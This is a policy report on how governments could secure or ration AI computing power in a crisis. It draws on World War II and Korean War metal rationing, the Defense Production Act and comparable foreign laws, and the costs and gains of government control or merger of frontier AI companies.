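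In March 2020, US government laboratories, universities and companies formed a consortium to provide supercomputers for research on COVID-19. It eventually had 43 members and supported more than 100 projects, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). The report proposed a permanent version for future emergencies. The consortium started operating within a week, partly because it could use the National Science Foundation's existing system for reviewing proposals. But it could handle only open, publishable research, and it delayed other science by taking over machines. The council worried that such diversions might hurt long-term competitiveness. The government has since set up a pilot office for the reserve, which NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, describes as inspired by the national stockpile of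 medical supplies.

For the United States, Carroll's approach seems the better starting point. American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so the government's main problem is getting secure access to it. A call-up contract is also less likely than a large stockpile to start a buying race, because it takes no chips away from other countries in peacetime. The government should still own a modest amount of capacity for the most secret work.

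### Public computers in other countries

Most other governments don't have that option because their countries have far less commercial compute. Several do have public computers for research and industry. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, Japan's ABCI 3.0 has about 6,100, and Germany's JUPITER, which the European Union and Germany funded jointly, has about 24,000. Scientists and companies use these machines every day, so they aren't strictly reserves, but a government could reassign them in an emergency, much as the COVID-19 consortium did. They are small by commercial standards. In 2026, Anthropic gave up a lease on about 50,000 chips of a similar generation.

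China relies more on coordination. Its "East Data, West Computing" program steers data centers toward western provinces with cheap power, and some local governments give smaller companies vouchers to help them rent compute. These policies distribute existing capacity, which would be useful in a shortage, but they don't set any aside.

The Gulf states are building computing capacity on a larger scale through state-backed companies such as Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in Abu Dhabi. These companies plan to sell most of that capacity to customers, many of them foreign. In a crisis, the host governments could try to keep the capacity for their own use, but they would risk losing the American chips and export licenses the companies depend on.

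## How the United States rationed steel, copper and aluminum in wartime

A government without a large reserve has to decide who gets the goods that factories still deliver. The United States had to do this in the Second World War, when weapons orders required more steel, copper and aluminum than was available. In 1940 it began to prioritize urgent orders, and by 1943 it was giving each government agency a fixed quantity of metal.

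A priority determines which orders a supplier fills first, while an allocation determines how much each user gets. If a mill has 100 tons of copper and orders for 105 tons, 20 of them urgent, a priority works well because the mill can fill the urgent orders first and make a few others wait. But if the urgent orders total 150 tons, putting them first doesn't help the mill choose among them.

### Priority ratings, 1940–42

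The first priority ratings ran from A to C, with ten levels in each letter, and a supplier had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2. A contractor could also apply its rating to its own purchases. A company with an A-1 order for tanks could put A-1 on its orders for steel, bearings and anything else it thought it needed, according to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 official history of the war administration.

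Officials had little reason to rate a contract below A-1, then the top grade, because they might be blamed if it ran late. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes the result, known as priorities inflation. So many orders were rated A-1 that officials split the grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA above it. AAA was meant for emergencies, but more than 60,000 orders received it during the war, according to *Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Donald Nelson, who headed the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of industry, compared the ratings to paper money losing its value.

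The main problem was that the government had ordered far too much. In the first six months of 1942, its purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the economy had ever produced in a year. Most military contracts came with high ratings, so a rating became only a "hunting license" for metal that might not exist. The board set quarterly amounts for each program, but the officials who issued ratings exceeded them, and ratings never expired. Applications for ratings reached 130,000 a week in June.

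Ratings also disrupted work already under way. A factory could drop a half-finished order for a more urgent one, then drop that order for another that was even more urgent. The Army eventually allowed such interruptions only when the new order would otherwise miss a date of real military importance. The problem would be worse in a chip fab, where each wafer is in production for about three months.

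Reed and colleagues still think a simple priority system can work when military orders take a small share of output and supplies are nearly sufficient.

### The Production Requirements Plan

The board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, which some manufacturers had used voluntarily since December 1941 and which became compulsory in the second half of 1942. Each plant reported its products, their ratings, its stocks of metal and what it would need in the coming months. The board compared the totals from these reports with expected supply and told each plant how much of each metal it could buy that quarter.

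This let the board see who was hoarding, and if it cut a plant's copper, it could also cut the steel that the plant could no longer use. But it had to make these decisions for between 10,000 and 30,000 plants (the official history gives both figures). Many makers of components did not know whether their parts would end up in a bomber or a tractor. Critics pointed out that a plant making a vital part for a bombsight could close because someone in Washington had lost its form.

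According to Reed and colleagues, the plan had a more basic defect in that it divided metal among factories while the military planned in ships and aircraft, so nobody could tell which weapons a cut in copper would delay. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that Novick, Anshen and Truppner's 1949 history of the controls put more weight on the shortage of staff and time and on opposition inside the board. The Army also disliked the plan, perhaps partly because it would have replaced the Army's own system of ratings. By November 1942, Time magazine was describing the plan as strangled by its own red tape.

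### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had been running the Army and Navy's joint munitions board, moved to the War Production Board in September 1942 to design a better rationing system. According to *Full Tide of War*, another part of the official history, he shut the rival factions in a room with British advisers who had flown over to explain how Britain rationed steel. The result was the Controlled Materials Plan, which Eberstadt announced on November 2. It took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July.

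The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. The government expected this to limit demand for most other things too, because a shipyard with less steel also needs fewer engines and welders.

Each quarter, government bodies called claimant agencies, which represented groups of users, first worked out how much metal their programs required. Contractors helped by preparing bills of materials, which list the metal in each product, under instructions in the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942). There were seven claimant agencies at first, including the Army, the Navy, the Maritime Commission, the Office of Civilian Supply and the Lend-Lease office, which supplied allies. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) lists fourteen by August 1943.

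The board's Requirements Committee compared the agencies' claims with the expected supply and gave each agency a quantity of metal to fit its programs into. The agency then divided its metal among its main contractors, giving each an allotment number that worked as a ration ticket. A contractor kept what it needed and passed the rest to its subcontractors, who did the same. Eventually the tickets reached the mills along with orders for metal. The mills filled those orders and reported their shipments to the board. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

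Some goods, such as common hardware, went to so many buyers that no single agency could represent their manufacturers, so the manufacturers applied directly to the board.

### A worked example

Suppose the mills expect to produce 100 tons of copper next quarter and four agencies ask for 150.

| Agency | Asks for (tons) | Receives (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 60 | 45 |
| Navy | 45 | 30 |
| Merchant shipping | 15 | 10 |
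| Civilian supply | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 150 | 100 |

The Army wanted its 60 tons for 300 vehicles, each containing a fifth of a ton of copper. With 45 tons it can have only 225, so it has to drop 75 or redesign the vehicles to use less copper. It gives 20 tons to a contractor that is building 100 of the vehicles. The contractor uses 12 tons itself and passes 8 to the company that makes the electric motors, and that company sends its ticket for 8 tons to a mill. The tickets in circulation add up to 100 tons, so the mills can honor all of them. Under the old ratings, the mills would have had 150 tons of top-rated orders and would generally have had to fill them in the order they arrived.

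An agency could also cheat by inflating its request. If the Army in this example expects to lose a quarter of its request, it can ask for 80 tons and get the 60 it wanted. Agencies did exaggerate in practice. The Aircraft Resources Control Office, which handled aluminum for planes, in effect kept two sets of books for a while. For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies together requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27 percent more than the expected supply.

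### Paperwork and the fight over shares

The Controlled Materials Plan was simpler than the system before it because Washington no longer tried to decide what each factory should get, but it still took eight months to go from announcement to full operation. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the plan are almost entirely about staffing, since few people who understood materials control wanted to move to Washington. The War Production Board had to open special schools to teach officials and businessmen the procedures. According to the board's December 1942 list, manufacturers of widely sold goods had to file a separate application for each of many product classes.

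Agencies still fought over metal under the plan, with each one on the Requirements Committee trying to protect its own share and shrink the others'. Military needs usually took priority, sometimes over equally good claims for railroads, mining machinery, workers' housing and allies. Supply officers also ordered much too early. Some shipyards were holding steel they couldn't use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines.

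Military leaders repeatedly sought control of the whole economy, but Roosevelt and Congress refused. Eberstadt lost his job in the struggle before his plan took effect. By one account, Roosevelt was about to replace Nelson in February 1943 with Bernard Baruch, whom the military favored, and Nelson saved his own job by firing Eberstadt hours earlier.

Others wanted a "czar" for each scarce good. After Japan had cut off more than 90 percent of American imports of crude rubber, Roosevelt created the post of Rubber Director within the War Production Board, and Nelson appointed a railroad president to it. The new synthetic rubber plants needed the same valves and other parts as the Navy and the oil refineries, but Nelson refused to let the director allot anything except rubber. A czar for AI chips would run into the same limit when the chips needed transformers or electric power.

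By then parts were often scarcer than metal. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still wait for turbines. From February 1943 the board therefore scheduled production of particular components, approving delivery dates and sometimes moving orders between factories. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had to work with ratings, metal allotments, production schedules and special directives at the same time, according to *General Priorities Program* in its official history.

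### Did the plan win the production war?

For decades most historians credited the Controlled Materials Plan with the rise in American munitions output, from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices. The journalist Eliot Janeway made this argument in an influential 1951 book. Reed and colleagues also say the plan helped make the increase possible, along with new metal plants that the government paid for.

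Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at the monthly figures and came to a very different conclusion. Munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Using statistical tests, they found that growth in most categories sped up just after Pearl Harbor and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition growth sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan had started.

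The metals themselves were no longer very scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, and both then fell because orders were falling. Agencies also didn't pass on all the metal they received, which suggests that users weren't desperate for it. In the last quarter of 1943, agencies issued tickets for only 88 percent of the expected aluminum and 96 percent of the expected copper.

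Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the delay in production mostly reflected the time it takes to build factories and train workers, and that high profits helped greatly to coordinate the mobilization, which they compare to a gold rush. Their evidence on timing seems to refute the claim that the plan caused the boom. It is less conclusive about whether the plan reduced waste, since rationing can save metal without raising total output. They found little sign of such savings, though they allow that the plan might have contributed somewhat to the rising productivity of shipyards and aircraft factories.

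In 1942 the board pressed the military to cut its programs to what industry could produce, a less celebrated reform that may have mattered more. The Army's supply program for that year fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, about what it received. According to the official history, no system of control could have worked without these cuts. Someone with enough authority has to decide to do less before an allocation plan can enforce that decision.

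### The plan returns in Korea

The Truman administration hoped to avoid such strict controls in the Korean War. It began by limiting civilian use. Time reported that it cut copper for non-defense uses by 15 percent for January and February 1951 and by 20 percent for March. Carmakers expected to build 10 percent fewer cars because they had no practical substitute for copper in radiators. These measures weren't enough, and by that summer the government was running a new Controlled Materials Plan under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

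The new version was easier for small users. Research laboratories could certify their own need for up to five tons of carbon steel a quarter, and smaller amounts of other metals, according to Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951). It was sensible not to make scientists compete with the Air Force for a few hundred pounds of steel.

Copper remained the weak point. Dorn (2024) argues in *Red gold* that the United States failed to get a strong international system for sharing metals, and that the compromises it accepted instead weakened the plan at home. Truman's domestic opponents then used the shortage to attack the controls. The war was limited and increasingly unpopular, and Reed and colleagues think strict controls added to the opposition to it. A government that rationed AI chips during a crisis short of war might face similar resistance.

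### What would carry over to AI chips

Some of the work of rationing would be much easier with chips than with metal. The War Production Board had to follow metal through tens of thousands of plants, whereas Nvidia alone supplies more than half of the world's AI compute and five American companies own most of it. Chips can be counted individually, and officials could learn a great deal from a few companies' records. An exemption like the one for laboratories could give universities a small amount of compute without a long application.

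The metals plan started so slowly that it was nearly irrelevant, but a slow start might also matter less in a chip crisis. War production rose from 2 percent of American output in 1939 to 40 percent in 1943, and *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* attributes most of this to economic growth and lower civilian investment. The country had idle workers and factories in 1940, so expansion relieved many shortages before rationing could. Advanced fabs were already full in 2026, and replacing destroyed ones would take years, so there would still be shortages to manage even if an allocation system took eight months to set up.

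Choosing what to ration would be harder with AI than it was in 1942. Reed and colleagues point out that steel, copper and aluminum happened to be both widely used and in short supply that year. The scarce input for AI keeps changing. Rationing finished chips would do little good if the shortage were in power for data centers.

Chips are also less interchangeable than metal, and even aluminum caused trouble when it arrived in the wrong shapes for aircraft parts. Ten thousand chips in one well-connected cluster can train a model that the same number scattered across the country cannot, and older chips may not run the newest models at all. A ration of 10,000 chips could be much more useful to one agency than to another. Officials could measure rations in units of computing power, but that would leave out differences in memory, networking and software.

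Rented compute would be harder to track than steel. Steel that went into a ship stayed there, so the board could check where it had gone. A hospital can use a chip in the morning and a weapons laboratory can use the same chip in the afternoon, and its owner can rent it to a foreign customer the next day. Officials would have to monitor how people used the chip for as long as it lasted. Unused rations would also waste more, because computing time, unlike steel, can't be stored. It would make sense to reassign unused computing time quickly.

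The biggest difference between wartime metals and AI chips is where the factories are. American mills had to fill orders backed by government allotments, but most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Washington could direct Nvidia's sales in the United States, but it couldn't make Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produce particular chips. If deliveries stopped altogether, the government would have no new chips to allocate, only the computers that companies already owned.

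Simple priority ratings would probably be enough at first for the Pentagon's own purchases, since even the spy agencies' $9 billion request was tiny compared with the spending of the large technology companies. The ratings would start to lose their value if the government treated frontier AI companies as defense contractors and let them pass top ratings on to their cloud providers and chip suppliers, because most of the market might then have top priority.

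The same inflation could happen between countries. If the United States, Japan and the European Union each declared their chip orders urgent, TSMC would face competing top priorities, much as American mills did in 1942. The Army and the Navy answered to the same president, who could back the board when it cut their programs, but governments competing for chips would have no such authority above them. Each would have a reason to exaggerate its needs and to suspect the others of doing the same.

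## Legal powers to take priority on private chips and data centers

The United States still has the Defense Production Act of 1950, the law behind metal rationing during the Korean War. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. The act very likely covers compute, since agencies already use it to buy software and IT services. Other governments have comparable laws, most of which are harder to trigger. All of these laws, including the American one, work best on companies and machines inside the country that passed them.

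### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I contains the compulsory powers, which let the president place priority orders, require a capable company to accept a contract it would rather refuse, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense needs. A priority order could get the Pentagon a cluster within about a month. A compelled contract could force a provider that avoids military work to serve the Pentagon, and an allocation could set how much cluster time hospitals, banks and AI companies each receive.

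Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting that market enough to cause hardship. Neither finding would be difficult to make if chip deliveries stopped.

Title III covers purchases, loans and subsidies that expand production. Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that a president could use it to buy GPUs for a public cloud and use Title I to give those orders priority. Transactions above $50 million normally need an act of Congress, but presidents can waive that requirement and often do. The tighter constraint is the fund that pays for these purchases, which can carry over only $750 million from year to year. That is enough to buy thousands of H100s, but a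 single large cluster holds many more.

The Pentagon's 2027 request for the Defense Production Act was about $30.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but the biggest items listed are chemicals, critical minerals and missiles. Title III support can go only to "domestic sources", which include Canadian companies and sometimes Australian and British ones. It could therefore help pay for chip packaging in Arizona, but not for rebuilding a fab in Taiwan. President Biden approved such support for advanced packaging in 2023.

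Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. Biden used it in a since-rescinded 2023 order to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Officials would need to know who owns and uses clusters before rationing them, so they would probably start by demanding this information. The maximum fine for ignoring a demand is $10,000, which is less than a cluster of 10,000 H100s earns in 20 minutes at September 2026 rental rates.

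The Act no longer lets the government take property outright. Congress let the part of the original Act that granted this power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government can still use the Act to direct what a company does with its chips without owning them.

### One order for cluster time

Suppose a government weapons laboratory needs 10,000 connected H100s for 60 days, but a biotech company's training run is using all of the only suitable cluster. The Commerce Department administers the rules for such a case, which are in Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

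The laboratory sends the cloud provider an order with a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is binding under the Act. The rating is either DO, the ordinary one, or DX, which is for a few programs of the highest priority and outranks DO. This order is rated DO, so the provider has 15 working days to accept or reject it.

The provider must reject the order if it can't meet the date, and must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject the order if the work would delay a rated order of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted. The biotech company's contract has no rating, so neither rule applies.

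Section 700.13(c) of the regulation lists cases in which a supplier *may* refuse, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Three matter for compute:

- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier doesn't provide the service. If the laboratory wants guards and staff with security clearances, and the provider has never offered them, it has a decent argument for refusing.
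- The supplier provides the service only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

The own-use exception could protect some very large clusters. A frontier AI company that sells access to its models but never rents out the machines it trains them on could refuse a priority order by arguing that nobody has been able to order time on those machines. The Commerce Department could override the refusal, but an official would have to decide to do so, and the company might challenge the decision in court.

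The provider rents out H100s every day, so it accepts the order. It saves the biotech company's half-trained model, clears the machines and hands them over. It can't charge the laboratory more than its other customers pay. At September's rental rates, the bill is about $47 million. If the job needs new network cables, the provider has to pass the rating on to the company that sells them, which then puts that order first too.

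The biotech company loses two months and probably can't recover the cost from anyone. Section 707 of the Act protects a supplier from liability for damages caused by complying with an order. Courts can read that protection broadly. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that military priorities could excuse the delays, even where officials had made only informal requests.

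It would also be hard to sue the government under the Takings Clause, the part of the Fifth Amendment that requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate at a low price, and the government requisitioned the mill's whole output. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and so owed the buyer nothing. But in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government diverted water that a paper mill had a right to use, and the Court required the government to compensate the mill. A biotech company with an ordinary cloud contract looks like the steel buyer, while one that leases particular racks of machines looks more like the paper mill.

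The Takings Clause therefore affects who pays for an order much more than whether the government can issue one. The laboratory pays the usual rent and the displaced customer bears the cost of the scarcity, so agencies are tempted to order more than they need.

### The tests so far

During the pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations gave vaccine contracts priority and redirected medical supplies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) allocated scarce supplies and restricted hoarding. It later said that it might not have had enough trained staff for this work. A lack of trained staff had slowed metal rationing in 1942. In the spring of 2020, the government also placed a rated order with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, which the company had never made. This comes close to compelling a new product, but it is weak evidence of what the law allows, because GM was already preparing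 to build ventilators with a company that made them and didn't challenge the order in court.

The government has come closest to using Title I against a frontier AI company on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face an order under the Act. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but a January memorandum from Hegseth had called for "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain threat. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), a Fox News article published in September, reported experts' warning that such laws had never been tested against frontier models. By then, President Trump was saying that existing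 laws, including the Act, already let the government rein in AI.

In June 2026 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for munitions, after the war with Iran had strained American stocks of interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). He was probably clearing the way for voluntary agreements between companies rather than compelling them. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", which is the wording of section 708. That section lets the government bring competitors together in voluntary agreements and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. The same power might well be needed in a chip shortage, because cloud companies that wanted to lend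 each other capacity or agree on a common queue would otherwise risk breaking competition law.

### What the courts would probably allow

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the government's possible demands by how far they go beyond buying an existing product. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers it well established that the government can demand priority access to a product that everyone else can buy. The imagined order for cluster time is a demand of this kind.

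The law is unsettled on whether the government can use the Act's allocation power to demand a service on new terms. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contract's restrictions, it would argue that the model is the same under either set of terms, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells, so the Pentagon would be demanding a product that doesn't exist. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. But the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so there is little case law.

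The legal case for forced retraining, in which Anthropic would have to train the safeguards out of Claude, is weaker because the result looks like a new product. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have interpreted the Act as letting the government compel companies to make things they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress meant to grant that power, it should have said so clearly. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a company's training choices as expression.

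The major questions doctrine strengthens Baker's point. Under it, courts want clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive claim vast powers, and the Supreme Court had recently relied on it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine seems less of a threat to chip rationing than to forced retraining, because the Act explicitly lets the president allocate materials and facilities, and the government rationed copper under it in the 1950s. A plan to set how much computing every company in the country could use would still invite a challenge, especially if the shortage came from an earthquake and the president had to explain how a chatbot company's share affected national defense.

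The Act's definition of national defense wouldn't by itself stop many plans, because it includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) writes that presidents of both parties have made the law a general tool for intervening in the economy. In October 2026, for example, the administration turned to it to raise fuel output and lower prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

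A company that received an aggressive order would most likely comply under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and ask a court for a restraining order within days. Often the government wouldn't need to issue the order. Rozenshtein notes that the threat of one only has to be credible enough to change what the company does, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

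### The December deadline

Most of the Act is temporary. Those provisions lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. Trump signed a stopgap spending law in early September that extended them again, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The relevant section of the bill, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), only changes the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026.

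Congress had not renewed the Act again by the end of November. Funding for the whole government expires on the same day as the Act, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a senator who expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. That stopgap would extend the Act only if it included a provision to do so, as the last one did.

A lapse would stop most new orders but leave some powers in place. During the 2025 lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new rated contracts but could arguably keep placing orders under those they had already signed. Congressional Research Service analysts note that the liability shield and the authority for voluntary agreements never expire. If TSMC's fabs stopped during a lapse, American cloud companies could still agree to share, but no agency could use a new rated contract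 to have its orders filled first.

A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, was before the House after a committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. It would extend most of the law to September 2031 and allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it looks because the president can declare a national emergency.

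Another clause of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), could matter more in a chip crisis. It would let the president control a material's general distribution in the civilian market for one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the authority to ration chips would expire well before the shortage ended. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed adding the same text to the annual defense authorization bill. According to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, the House passed the defense bill in July by only 216 votes to 212, after Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version over the Iran war.

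### Europe's crisis stage

The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, contains a power much like the American priority order, but the European Commission can use it only during a "crisis stage". The Commission has to propose that stage, and the Council, where the member governments vote, has to activate it. The shortage must be serious enough to endanger critical sectors such as energy, health or defense.

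The Commission can then send priority-rated orders for chips at a fair price. An order overrides the company's other contracts and protects the company from claims by customers whose deliveries are delayed as a result. The company can object that it lacks the capacity or that the order would impose an unreasonable burden. Only certain plants have to comply, mainly those that hold a special status under the law or agreed to take such orders in return for public money.

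This would do very little for AI, because European fabs mostly make chips for cars, industry and power equipment. The crisis stage covers only chips and the materials for making them, so the Commission could not use it to claim time on computing clusters. The Commission has been working on a revision of the Chips Act, usually called Chips Act 2.0, but stronger orders would not produce AI chips until Europe had a fab that could make them.

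National governments can sometimes move faster. When the Dutch government intervened at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, it used a Dutch law from 1952.

### Mobilization laws in Asia

China's powers are the broadest once the state has declared mobilization. Its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the authorities requisition equipment, facilities and other property from companies and individuals when state reserves fall short. The authorities have to return what they can after use and pay compensation. A 2020 revision of the National Defense Law added threats to China's "development interests" to the grounds for mobilization, and the government could argue that losing access to AI chips is such a threat.

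These laws would apply to SMIC's fabs and Alibaba's data centers. They could probably also apply to foreign plants in China, including SK Hynix's large memory factory in Wuxi. But seizing a fab doesn't guarantee that it will keep producing chips, because it would still need foreign parts and engineers.

Taiwan has more at stake than any other government because TSMC is there. Its All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act has ministries survey factories and supplies and plan how to use them in a war. The president can also issue emergency decrees, which the legislature must approve within ten days. Under such a decree, Taiwan could probably tell TSMC which customers' chips to make first, though this power would be of little use if a blockade cut off the island's fuel.

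In peacetime, South Korea's Price Stabilization Act lets the government tell producers of essential goods how much to make, whom to supply and how much to export, for up to five months at a time. Officials used it for face masks in 2020 and for urea solution, which diesel trucks need, in 2021. Ordinary memory chips might qualify as essential in a severe shortage, but it would be harder to justify including high-bandwidth memory, since hardly any Korean household buys it. In a war, separate requisition laws would apply.

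Japan has a similar law from the 1973 oil crisis, which it used in 2020 to make manufacturers sell masks to the state. Japan also requires companies that take its subsidies for advanced fabs to keep producing for at least ten years and to increase output in a shortage. Because the companies agreed to these conditions in advance, they may resist them less than an order issued during a crisis.

### Where each power stops

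| Law | Fabs | Data centers | Beyond the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | Those in the United States, including TSMC's in Arizona | Yes, including rented cluster time | Can direct American companies, but not TSMC's plants in Taiwan |
| EU Chips Act, crisis stage | Plants with special status or public aid on that condition | No | No |
| Chinese mobilization laws | Yes | Yes | No |
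| Taiwanese emergency powers | Yes, including most of TSMC | Probably | TSMC's foreign plants answer to their host governments too |
| South Korean supply orders | Output of goods the state deems essential | Mainly under wartime requisition laws | Can limit exports, but not run plants in China |
| Japanese supply orders and subsidy conditions | Yes | Little clear authority | No |

The US government could order TSMC's Arizona subsidiary to process the Pentagon's wafers first, but an American priority rating has no legal force at the packaging plants in Taiwan. To partly address this, allies including Japan and South Korea have agreed to encourage their companies to put American defense orders first. The companies can decline, and their governments might want the same chips.

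Data centers abroad could cause sharper disputes because two governments can have a plausible claim to the same machines. Suppose an American provider receives a rated order, and the only free cluster it owns is in France, where the government has just requisitioned it. The provider can obey the American government by giving the Pentagon remote access, or obey the French government by refusing. Section 707 would protect the provider if the displaced customer sued in an American court, but a French judge wouldn't have to apply it. The French government controls the building and its power supply, while the provider can lock the machines from Seattle, so each could stop the other from using the cluster but couldn't use it alone.

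## Government control of frontier AI companies

A priority order gives a government time on a company's machines, but the company still decides which models to train and who may use them. A government that wants to make those decisions has to control the company. Full nationalization makes the state the owner, while soft nationalization leaves the company in private hands and gives officials influence through contracts, approvals or board seats. Most of these forms of control would not give a government any more chips.

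### From favored contracts to ownership

The mildest form of government control is a favored contract, in which the government pays a company well or speeds up its building permits and expects cooperation in return. If chips are scarce, the deal could include time on a computing cluster. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, suggests that officials could also press chip suppliers to serve cooperative companies first.

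Requiring approval before release lets officials decide when the public gets a new model. This frees chips only indirectly. Serving a popular model takes a great deal of compute, so a company that has to delay a release can use the chips it would have needed for something else. The government needs a separate power to decide how those chips are used.

An equity stake gives the government votes, perhaps a board seat, and a better view of the company's chip contracts. Some stakes are "golden shares", which carry a veto over particular decisions. The US government has held one in U.S. Steel since 2025. A golden share in a cloud company could let officials stop the company from renting scarce machines to foreign customers. An ordinary minority stake would add little to what officials can already do by order.

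A state-directed program would combine several companies' compute to train the models the government chooses, even if shareholders kept their shares. Until compute was combined this way, a country could not train a larger model than its best-equipped company could alone. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. The commission's reason was competition with China, not a shortage of chips.

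Full ownership would add less compute than one might expect, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. A government that bought Anthropic would get its models, any staff who stayed, and its leases, including the obligation to pay rent. To own a large number of chips, it would have to take over part of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### What a merger would gain

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, split equally among four companies, and each company uses 10 of its 25 units to train its next model. The rest goes to customers and experiments. A merged program could put 40 units into a single run. The compute that a run needs is roughly

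*training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens*

where parameters are the numbers that the model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Developers usually get the best results by increasing both together, so four times the compute allows a model with twice the parameters, trained on twice the data.

Each company could train the same model alone, but it would take four times as long, so a three-month run would last a year. In normal times, the company would do better to wait for more chips. If its compute grew as fast as the world's stock has since 2022, it would have four times as much in about 14 months. If chip supply halted, its compute would not grow, and merging would be the quickest way to a larger model. This is the main reason to think scarcity would push governments toward merging companies.

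The gain comes only once, though, and companies also make progress by finding better training methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that such improvements halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Suppose a merged program improved its methods at half that speed. After 32 months, the separate companies would need a sixteenth as much compute as at the start, and the merged program a quarter. Since the merged program has four times the chips, the two would then be level, and the merged program would fall behind after that. Replacing a destroyed fab could easily take longer, so a merger could lose its advantage before the shortage ended.

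Nobody knows how much a merger would slow research. The merger might speed research up at first, because four teams would share their secrets and stop repeating one another's experiments. But the pooled chips would not work as one machine, because they sit in distant data centers. Google also trains its models on TPUs while OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's GPUs, so engineers would have to rewrite a lot of software.

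### Why a government might leave the companies alone

A government that wants one very large model may need only priority orders. It could require cloud companies to reserve their clusters for a single developer for three months and then return the machines to their usual customers. The government would not have to run an AI company, and the arrangement would be easy to end.

Government control may also drive staff to leave. jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier AI company, imagines a government forcing one such company to remove its model's safeguards. A few senior safety researchers quit, the company reorganizes to cover their absence, investors become alarmed, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. Parts of this scenario are plausible, because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements and many of the most important researchers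 are already rich. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't caught up with the leaders when jhallard was writing, which suggests that money and chips aren't enough.

This argument applies best to pressure on a single company. If the government merged all the frontier AI companies, a researcher who quit would have no American competitor to join and would have to go abroad or leave the field. jhallard also concedes that the staff's leverage may shrink as companies automate their research. In a chip shortage, automation would strengthen the case for merger, because AI systems that do research need chips.

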